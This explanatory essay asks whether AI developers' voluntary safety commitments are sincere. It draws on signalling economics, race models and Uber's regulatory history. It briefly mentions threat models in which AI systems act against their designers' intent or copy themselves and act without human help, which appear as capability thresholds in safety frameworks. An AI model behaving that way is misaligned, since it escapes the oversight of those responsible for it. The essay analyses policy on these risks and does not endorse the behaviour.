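# Are AI Companies' Safety Commitments Sincere? Evidence from Ride-Sharing, Cryptocurrency and AI

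## What AI companies promised, and four explanations of why

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, and in some cases stop training or releasing a model whose dangers they cannot control. These promises are voluntary safety commitments when no law requires a company to make or keep them, and until recently nearly all of them were voluntary. Observers disagree about the motive. Some think the companies really fear what they are building. Others think the promises are advertising, and others that they are a way to discourage legislation. Still others think the fear is real but that competition will override it.

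### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and several other developers made the first joint set of promises to the US government in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight. The companies would attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what new models can do, study social harms, and build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. None of the eight required a company to hold back a model. The promises covered only models more powerful than a company's best existing one, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

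That changed in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including some the UK government highlighted as coming from China and the Middle East, signed a set of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text also says their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

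Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Some of these commitments have since become legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice puts similar duties on its signatories (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). But the companies still decide most of what goes into these frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties, it kept its older framework as the foundation and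 noted that some of its internal practices voluntarily go beyond what the law requires.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning harm that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the system laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a listed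 set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and act without human help. Each level required its own safeguards. At level 3, for example, security had to be good enough that criminals, as opposed to states, were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if a model reaches a level before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could scale up its models faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, the company dropped the pause commitment.

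OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere's had neither.

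These promises are weaker than they look, partly because companies revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. Some promises also contain an escape clause, which lets the company relax them if competitors do not follow similar rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in its April 2025 revision, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause can let the least careful serious competitor set the standard for everyone.

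### Four explanations

The companies themselves attribute their promises to genuine concern about AI's dangers. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it named two: people using AI to build weapons, and AI systems causing destruction by acting against their designers' intent. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top", in which a company has to solve safety problems before it can build a bigger model. One footnote in the policy is hard to explain as marketing. When Anthropic measured how much danger its model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the existing danger, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. OpenAI's leaders use similar terms. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as their reason both for building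 AI and for limiting how far it outstrips people. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards.

Critics see commercial advantage instead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of not wanting "to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He was talking about efforts to restrict Chinese models that anyone can download, so the remark applies to safety frameworks only if the companies have the same motive for both. In September 2026 he widened the charge, saying that large companies were stirring up fear for political ends (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also said Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking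 for anything in return, and preferred product liability to a system of government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). His reasoning seems to be that a company afraid of its own product can stop, so one that also asks for an approval system probably wants the barrier to entry.

A safety promise can benefit a company in more than one way. Meyer (2023), in *It's not just A.I. companies begging for more regulation*, pointed out that large companies can afford to comply with rules that smaller ones cannot, that public distrust holds back sales, and that businesses prefer rules they can foresee. A promise may also serve as pre-emptive self-regulation, in which an industry adopts its own rules to make stricter law less likely. The White House text seems to count against this explanation, since its stated purpose was to advance a legal regime,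 though a legislator could also take it as a reason to wait. Some promises also require nothing beyond what a company would already do. The companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which any company would want to do anyway, so keeping that promise is no evidence of concern for anyone else.

A third explanation is that the concern is real but competition overrides it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. Gallagher explains their reasoning. Training a leading model costs billions, and the investors and computing providers who pay for it will not tolerate promises that cut into returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety must behave like one that maximises profit. People inside Anthropic have described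 this pressure themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but the pressure he describes arises during testing, well before anyone has to decide whether to pause. OpenAI now makes a related argument for shared rules. According to the news site ai-today.org's summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

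The fourth explanation is that a company may not have a single motive. Founders, staff and investors may want different things, and the people who draft a promise may mean it while investors merely find it useful. OpenAI is the obvious candidate. Its board removed Altman in November 2023, citing a lack of confidence in him, and he returned five days later with a reconstructed board. According to Wikipedia, roughly half of its safety researchers left during 2024, citing the company's neglect of safety goals. Even this kind of evidence can be disputed. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", which would make it publicity rather than a sign of internal conflict.

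Most of these explanations can be true together. Safe products often sell better, so concern about safety and commercial advantage can favour the same decisions for years. Meyer thought the truth about AI leaders' calls for regulation probably lay somewhere between the cynical and the sincere motives. The third explanation includes the first and adds a prediction about how it ends. The fourth, divided motives, is compatible with all the others. Only the strong form of the second, in which the concern is a pretence, conflicts with the first and third. It can't be true of the same person as they are, but it could be true of the same company if that company employs thousands of people.

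All four explanations lead to the same behaviour while a promise is easy to keep. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, since sincere and insincere speakers can both make them. The explanations lead to different behaviour once keeping the promise starts to harm the company.

| If this explanation is right | When the promise becomes expensive | When a law would bind every company |
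|---|---|---|
| Genuine concern | The company pays: it delays the model, loses sales and publishes results that embarrass it | It supports the law, including the parts that hurt its own business |
| Commercial advantage | It keeps the cheap parts and drops, narrows or reinterprets the costly ones | It supports rules that burden rivals and resists rules that burden itself |
| Concern overridden by competition | It keeps the promise while it has a lead and relaxes it when rivals catch up | It asks for the law, which would take away the rivals' advantage |
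| Motives that differ inside the company | Staff resign or leak, executives and board members clash, and whoever holds power decides | People from the same company press for different things |

The table makes these predictions look more distinct than they are. A sincere company might break a promise because it believes that falling behind would leave the field to less careful developers, which is roughly the reason Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite. Genuine concern is therefore compatible with both keeping a promise and breaking it, so outsiders have to look at how the company broke it, including whether it admitted the change and what it offered instead. In the column on law, the second and third explanations may predict much the same thing, because if competition can override a company's framework, it can presumably override its lobbying too.

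A recent case shows the difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at that point. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the systems it monitors. A genuinely concerned company should act this way, but one thinking mainly of its reputation might have done the same. The pause followed a damaging security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share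 AI models, and OpenAI gave the news of Astra's delay to a reporter first. The two-week pause also doesn't test the third explanation much. A better test would be what OpenAI does if a rival releases a similar model while its own is on hold.

### The comparison with other industries

AI companies are not the first to call for rules after a period of very fast growth. In 2023, Meyer heard the head of the Finnish delivery company Wolt ask for more regulation of gig work. The industry had once been desperate to avoid regulation, partly because light rules let it undercut older competitors such as taxi firms. The Wolt executive's reason was an example of the third explanation: he complained that his company treated its couriers well and a competitor gained an advantage by not doing so.

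Ride-sharing and cryptocurrency have longer records than AI, and firms in both have gone through a sequence that can serve as a yardstick, the speed-over-compliance pattern:

1. The firm enters a market ahead of the rules or against them.
2. It grows fast.
3. It faces enforcement, or wins a change in the law that makes its business legal.
4. It presents itself as responsible.
5. It then behaves in ways that outsiders can check against the new image.

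The early stages often involve regulatory entrepreneurship, which means running a business whose plan depends on getting the law changed. The first four stages fit both a firm that has reformed and one that has only changed its advertising, so telling them apart depends on the fifth.

AI companies fit the pattern loosely. They mostly entered the market before rules existed rather than by breaking them, although authors and media companies have sued OpenAI for alleged copyright infringement. They also reached the fourth stage early. Anthropic published its framework before any law required one, so it cannot have been a response to punishment, as a ride-sharing firm's change of tone might be. Anthropic could still have been trying to avoid stricter rules.

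### Sincerity and reliability

Whether a company means its promise is a separate question from whether others can rely on it. A company with no interest in safety will reliably keep a promise if a regulator can fine it for breaking it, or if its own business requires the same thing, as with guarding model weights. A company that cares a great deal about safety may still break its promise because a competitor has caught up. Statements, internal records and choices that involve a sacrifice help show whether a company is sincere. Reliability depends more on who can change the promise, who checks it and what happens after a breach. Anthropic's 2023 policy made changes harder by requiring board approval after consultation with a separate trust, but both bodies belong to the company's own structure.

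In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund treat the two questions separately. They largely accepted Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pause commitment. Before the change, they had also thought the company was unlikely ever to pause.

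## When a promise tells outsiders anything: the theory

Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1970s. They ask what one party should believe when another has information it needs but may gain by distorting the truth. That information might be how dangerous a product is or how much its maker cares about the danger.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and the receiver can't check it. Such talk can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk between a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. They proved that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a rough category that the fact falls into.

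Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger, and the company wants them 0.1 weaker. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would report 0.1 too low. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 back, the company would understate the danger further, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from exact figures. But the company can still report honestly if it uses two categories, "low" for everything below 0.7 and "high" for everything above it, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose danger is exactly 0.7 would like safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by mislabeling, and companies on either side of 0.7 do best with the honest label. The regulator learns which range the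 danger is in, but "low" covers 70% of the scale. If the company wanted safeguards 0.25 weaker or more, the regulator couldn't rely on it to report even these two categories honestly.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both parties want the same thing, but if one party's gain is always the other's loss, the sender's messages are no better than "babbling", the technical term for messages unrelated to the facts. AI companies and the public are somewhere between these extremes. No company wants to cause a catastrophe, but a company collects the revenue from a risky release and bears only part of the harm.

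A promise can also be more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to statements that others can verify, where the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. Safety frameworks contain statements from both ends. Outsiders can't check a company's claim that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, but they can check whether it published test results with its latest model.

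### Costly signals

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how an action can reveal a quality that anyone could claim to have. In a simplified version of his example, some workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, but a year of it takes 1 unit of effort for the less productive workers and only half a unit for the more productive ones. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers enrol because they gain 1 in wages for 0.75 in effort. The others don't, because they would need 1.5 in effort for the same gain. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education. This works only if employers require between one and two years, since everyone would enrol for less and nobody would for more.

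The same reasoning gives a condition for any act that is meant to prove sincerity:

cost to a sincere firm < reward for being believed < cost to an insincere firm

A delayed release loses an AI company the same sales whether or not it is sincere, but a sincere company also values avoiding the danger. If a delay loses $300 million in sales, a company that would have paid $200 million to avoid the danger counts its net loss as $100 million, while a company that doesn't care about the danger loses the full $300 million. If a reputation for safety then brings in $150 million through customers, recruits and friendlier regulators, only the sincere company delays. If the reputation becomes worth $400 million, both delay, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart. So the more the public rewards companies for seeming careful, the more a company has to sacrifice to show that it is sincere.

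*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. It also points out that a signal's meaning can shift as people respond to perverse incentives.

### Costly signals from AI companies

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price "if they back down or fail to make good". That is broader than Spence's idea, because a public promise can count if breaking it hurts enough. They distinguish four mechanisms, which come from Quek's work on how states make their intentions believable, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

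- Tying hands means making a commitment that is expensive only if the sender breaks it, such as a public promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender accepts from the start, such as building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does in the meantime. Continuing verification of AI systems is an example.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back through later conduct. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

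The report compared two companies. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and tests, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. According to the CSET report, Anthropic thereby avoided "frantic corner-cutting" of the kind that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off, gave up possible revenue, and made its safety commitments more credible. The authors classed the delay as an installment cost and regarded it as a more successful signal than the system card. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison led to a clash there.)

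The delay certainly looks like a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document, but it may still not meet the separating condition. A company that was short of computing power, or unsure that its product was good enough, might have waited too. A company that waits for a rival to go first gives up the lead but not the whole market. *Decoding Intentions* also says that Anthropic's purpose was to promote industry norms and not to win market share later. But outsiders are trying to infer that purpose from the delay, so they can't also use it as a reason to believe the signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, which makes it easy for an outsider to misjudge how much a company gave up.

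A promise is harder to judge if insincere actors gain more from being believed than sincere ones do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this problem formally, using governments. A state about to acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI wants to convince a rival that it won't use the AI to destroy the rival, which might otherwise attack first. An aggressive state gains more from calming the rival because it can then exploit its advantage. It will therefore match any up-front cost that a restrained state would accept, so the rival learns nothing from sunk costs. The parallel with companies is loose, because they answer to courts, customers and investors. Still, a company that expected AI to make it dominant might fund safety research for years if that kept regulators away.

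Tying hands does better in their model. If the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than what even an aggressive state would gain from breaking it, both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. The rival can then rely on the promise, even though it learns nothing about the state's intentions. For an AI company, a fine larger than the profit from an unsafe release would have the same effect. A safety framework without such a penalty depends on the damage that breaking it would do to the company's reputation, which may be small.

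Patell and Guest raise one more difficulty, which they call "type shift". Signalling models usually assume that an actor is either sincere or not and stays that way, but leaders leave or change their minds. A sacrifice a company made in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about the people running it in 2026. Costs can shift as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) pointed out in comments on a draft California report that more capable models may earn more, so a company loses more if it has to delay one to keep its transparency promises.

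### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Few real acts separate sincere from insincere companies perfectly. Most are just more common among one kind than the other, and Bayes' rule shows how far such an act should change an outsider's mind. Write the starting belief as odds, then multiply by the ratio of how often sincere firms perform the act to how often commercial ones do:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere firms that do it ÷ share of commercial firms that do it)

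The percentages in the next table are illustrative guesses. A "commercial" firm cares about safety only as far as it is profitable. The calculation starts over for each act, first from even odds that the firm is commercial, then from higher and lower odds.

| Act | Sincere firms that do it | Commercial firms that do it | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
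|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 80% | 54% | 23% | 83% |
| Refuses something valuable, at real cost | 40% | 5% | 89% | 67% | 97% |
| Drops a pledge under competition | 60% | 90% | 40% | 14% | 73% |

Publishing a framework is very weak evidence that a company is sincere, because nearly every company does it. A costly refusal is strong evidence because, although most sincere firms in the example never make one, commercial firms do so even more rarely. Dropping a pledge is weak evidence against a company if competition would push most sincere firms to drop theirs too.

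Not publishing a framework can be more informative than publishing one. If 95% of sincere firms and 80% of commercial ones publish a framework, a firm that seemed equally likely to be either has only a 20% chance of being sincere if it publishes none. Keeping a pledge under competition can also be informative. If 40% of sincere firms and 10% of commercial ones would do so, keeping the pledge raises a firm's chance of being sincere from 50% to 80%.

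These results depend on the guessed probabilities. If 20% of commercial firms would make the costly refusal, perhaps because the publicity is worth having, the chance that a firm making it is sincere falls from 89% to 67%. If only 20% of sincere firms would drop a pledge under competition, dropping one lowers the chance of sincerity to 18%. People who disagree about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite may disagree mainly about what share of sincere firms would drop a pledge. Once a law requires every developer to publish a framework, as California's now does for the largest, sincere and commercial firms publish equally often, so publishing is no evidence of sincerity.

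Multiplying the effects of several acts is also risky. If the three acts in the table were independent, a firm that had done all of them would come out at 86%. But a commercial firm that has decided to build a reputation for safety will probably both publish a framework and look for something to refuse, so the second act adds less than the table implies.

Toner called OpenAI's August 2026 training pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Suppose we first thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was sincere. If a commercial company in its position would pause half as often as a sincere one, the pause raises that chance to 67%. But the pause followed a security incident, and if that incident would have led commercial companies to pause 90% as often as sincere ones, the chance rises to only 53%.

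### Promising just enough to stop a law

A company can gain more from a promise than being believed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models pre-emptive self-regulation, an idea borrowed from the economics of monopoly, where an established firm may act to keep a competitor out of its market. In the paper's model, firms regulate themselves to keep the public from entering politics.

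The companies first decide what safety measures to adopt voluntarily. The public sees the measures and decides whether campaigning for a law is worth the trouble. If it campaigns, both sides lobby and a law results. The companies can foresee this, so they work out how much they would have to do to keep the public from campaigning.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, but winning it would take 30 in money and effort, leaving 70. If companies voluntarily do things worth slightly more than 70 to the public, the public has no reason to campaign. If the law would have cost the companies 60 and the voluntary measures cost 35, they save 25, the public is no worse off, and nobody has to spend anything on a political fight. If a campaign would take more than 100, the companies face no threat and do nothing. As campaigning takes less money and effort, the companies have to offer more and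 they save less.

Nobody in this story cares about safety for its own sake, yet society gains. The size of the promise also reveals nothing about the companies' motives, since it depends on how seriously they take the threat of a law. (In a test on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases more where the threat was greater.)

The good outcome depends on companies delivering what the public thinks it is getting. The measures in the model are real investments, whereas an AI company can rewrite its framework. If measures that looked worth 70 turn out to be worth 40, the public is 30 worse off than if it had campaigned for the law, and the best moment for passing one may have gone. The model also assumes that the people who would campaign represent everyone at risk. That may be roughly true of a polluted town, but it is harder to believe about a catastrophe whose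 victims could live anywhere.

The effect of self-regulation also depends on what the government would do otherwise. *When Firms Self-Regulate*, a later model, concludes that self-regulation benefits society if the regulator's only alternative is a binding rule, but harms it if the regulator would settle for a voluntary agreement. The harm presumably arises because the company acts early to avoid promising more in a negotiation. This result is uncomfortable for AI, where governments negotiated the 2023 and 2024 pledges as voluntary agreements. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that such agreements may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. In that case, there was no coming law for the AI pledges to prevent.

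A weak promise isn't good evidence of bad faith either. Maxwell argued in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a company able to comply cheaply may limit its self-regulation, because doing more would reveal its low costs and invite strict enforcement later. The number of companies taking part also matters. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* that modest voluntary programmes weakened demand for legislation only when nearly every company in the industry joined.

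### Why a company that fears disaster might still cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, in which every team wants to avoid an AI disaster but most still take risks. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

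Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When the maximum μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. The team keeps lowering its safety until gain and loss are equal, which happens at

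s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team settles on a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. This is worse for all of them than being careful together. A team has an 8% chance of ending up with a working AI of its own, and it would have a 20% chance if something forced everyone to be fully safe. So a company could cut its own safety measures, ask for a law against doing so, and mean it.

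The risk changes with the number of rivals, how much they dislike losing to each other, and what they know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
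| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals make every column worse here, but they can lower the risk when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

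Surprisingly, information can make a team less safe. A team that doesn't know its own strength picks a middling level of safety, but one that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams know each other's strength, the strongest always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-strongest team divided by e, the level of enmity. This is just low enough that the runner-up has no reason to take bigger risks to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 1 or more ahead chooses full safety. This is what we would expect if competition overrides real concern.

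Companies publish test results under their safety frameworks, and those results show rivals who is ahead. The model includes this drawback of openness but not the benefit, because it has no customers, journalists or regulators who could use the same results to punish a careless company. It also leaves out that real companies release AI models repeatedly, that several of them can make money at once, and that some safety work makes a product better. Without these simplifications, the pressure might be much weaker. The direction of the effect is still plausible, which is why the Bayes example assumes that 60% of sincere firms would drop a pledge under competition.

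### What the models need from evidence

None of these models can show whether a particular company is sincere until someone estimates the model's inputs. Sales lost to a delay can sometimes be estimated from a company's accounts, but what the company would have given up anyway to avoid the danger has to be inferred from its other choices. Applying the pre-emption model requires knowing which law would have passed if companies had promised nothing. In the race model, e describes what executives want, and they have a strong incentive to say that it is low.

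The most important number in the Bayes example is how often a commercially motivated company does something that looks like a sacrifice. It is also the hardest to get. Estimating it takes companies whose motives are known from something other than their public statements, such as internal messages that were leaked or disclosed in a lawsuit.

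## Ride-sharing: what Uber's leaked and court records show

Uber is one of the few companies whose safety promises outsiders can compare with a large set of internal records. A former lobbyist leaked its executives' messages, and lawsuits have forced it to hand over accounts and safety data. It has also gone through all five stages of the speed-over-compliance pattern.

### How a business can plan on changing the law

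*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) coined that term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Ordinary corporate lobbying is mostly defensive. Carmakers, for example, have long fought stricter emissions rules, but their original business plans didn't depend on changing the law. Uber, by contrast, started a taxi-like service in cities that required taxi licences and strictly limited their number.

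Pollman and Barry's 2016 draft of the article describes how such companies begin operating in a legal grey area, or create one. Uber could argue that the taxi rules did not apply to it because the officials who wrote them had never imagined a smartphone app. The company cares less about whether the argument is correct than about being open for business while regulators decide what to do. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce the law is as useful to the company as a formal change in the law. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop. In Paris, it paid the fines of drivers whom the police caught.

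The company then tries to grow "too big to ban". Pollman and Barry give the example of Uber, which cut fares by a quarter in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. The low prices attracted customers who would complain if a city took the service away.

When regulators act, the company asks those customers for help. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In New York, where Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also lobbied in conventional ways,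 and hired David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign.

Research on campaigns between 2012 and 2019 linked companies' mobilisation of users to more legalisation of ride-sharing, but also to stricter rules for it. This may be because legislators who couldn't ban a popular service bargained over its terms instead.

According to Pollman and Barry, the strategy works better for a company that can add users cheaply, contact them instantly and tell which legislator represents them. It also helps if the service appeals both to affluent people, whose views influence policy most, and to people with modest incomes, whose stories win sympathy. Uber's advertisements in New York featured drivers who had struggled to pay their mortgages.

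Whether a company defies a law also depends on the kind of law. A company can treat a civil fine as a business expense, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. Mobile payment firms held back in states where running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony. City and state laws are easier to challenge than national ones, because a company can choose where to fight first and can survive losing in some places. When Portland resisted, Uber opened in the surrounding suburbs and waited for residents to pressure the city. Politicians are also easier to sway than judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, had popular products, but both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court.

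### The 2013 white paper

Uber began with professional drivers in licensed, commercially insured cars, while its competitors Lyft and Sidecar let ordinary people carry passengers in their own vehicles. Uber stayed out of that business for more than a year. In April 2013 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick (2013), announced in *Uber Policy White Paper 1.0* that if a competitor had operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement, Uber would interpret this as "tacit approval" and launch its own version.

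In the white paper, Kalanick called the rivals' approach "quite aggressive". He said they were betting that Uber would be too wary to follow them and that regulators could not stop them "before they have a critical mass of consumer support". He thought both bets were paying off. A longer version of the paper listed New York, Seattle, Chicago, Boston and California as places where regulators had chosen not to enforce their rules, and Austin and Philadelphia as places where they had. Uber's licensed partners had to buy cars and commercial insurance and spend thousands of dollars on licences, so Lyft and Sidecar could offer far cheaper rides.

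This is an early example of a company abandoning restraint because its competitors had shown none. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, later reasoned similarly, and Anthropic also pointed to less careful rivals when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026. But the white paper gives the risk of fines or criminal charges for drivers as Uber's reason for holding back, and doesn't say that Uber had thought unlicensed rides were dangerous. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly competition can end a company's caution about the law than of what happens to a real concern for safety.

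Edelman (2015), in *Whither Uber?*, suggested that Uber could instead have given regulators evidence against its competitors, sued those competitors for unfair competition, or asked a city with poor taxi service for a temporary waiver. In 1967, when federal rules kept air fares high, Southwest Airlines planned flights only within Texas, where those rules did not apply. According to Edelman, Southwest looked for a lawful way to enter the market because breaking the rules would have brought immediate penalties that could have ended the company. Kalanick had seen regulators let Lyft operate and did not fear such penalties.

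The white paper also contained voluntary safety commitments. Uber promised at least $1 million of insurance per incident on every ridesharing trip, and background checks with stricter criteria than any local regulator's. Edelman's account casts doubt on both promises. Commercial drivers typically had to give fingerprints, while Uber's checks relied on the name a driver submitted, so someone with a criminal record could use a friend's details. The checks also covered only the previous seven years. In a lawsuit by California prosecutors, 25 drivers turned out to have passed Uber's checks although they would have failed the more thorough ones the law allowed.

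Uber's insurance promise covered trips that a passenger had requested, but not the time drivers spent on the road waiting for a request. Ride-sharing companies historically refused to cover accidents during that time, and a personal insurer would also reject the claim if it learned what the driver was doing, so drivers had a reason to lie to their insurers. Uber could keep its promise as worded and still leave people exposed to a risk that its business had created. In July 2015, a California law closed this gap in coverage for injuries and damage to others.

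Kalanick had also promised not to launch where regulators cracked down on a competitor within 30 days. But when Pennsylvania's utility regulator ordered Uber itself to stop, the company kept operating. A prosecutor there said he had never seen "this level of blatant defiance" in more than two decades of practice. In November 2015 two administrative judges called for a $49 million penalty, which the regulator later cut to about $11.4 million.

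### What executives knew

In July 2022 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the Guardian and other news organisations published the first stories from the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 emails, text messages and other documents dating from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, who had been Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked the documents.

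The files leave little doubt that senior people at Uber knew they were operating illegally in at least some countries. ICIJ reported that the head of global communications wrote "We're just fucking illegal" to a colleague while governments were trying to shut the service down in Thailand and India. When a consultant asked how to prepare for the launch in Poland, MacGann replied that Uber simply launched and that legal and regulatory trouble followed. Uber publicly argued in many disputes that the taxi rules did not apply to it, but some of its executives evidently didn't believe this, at least not everywhere.

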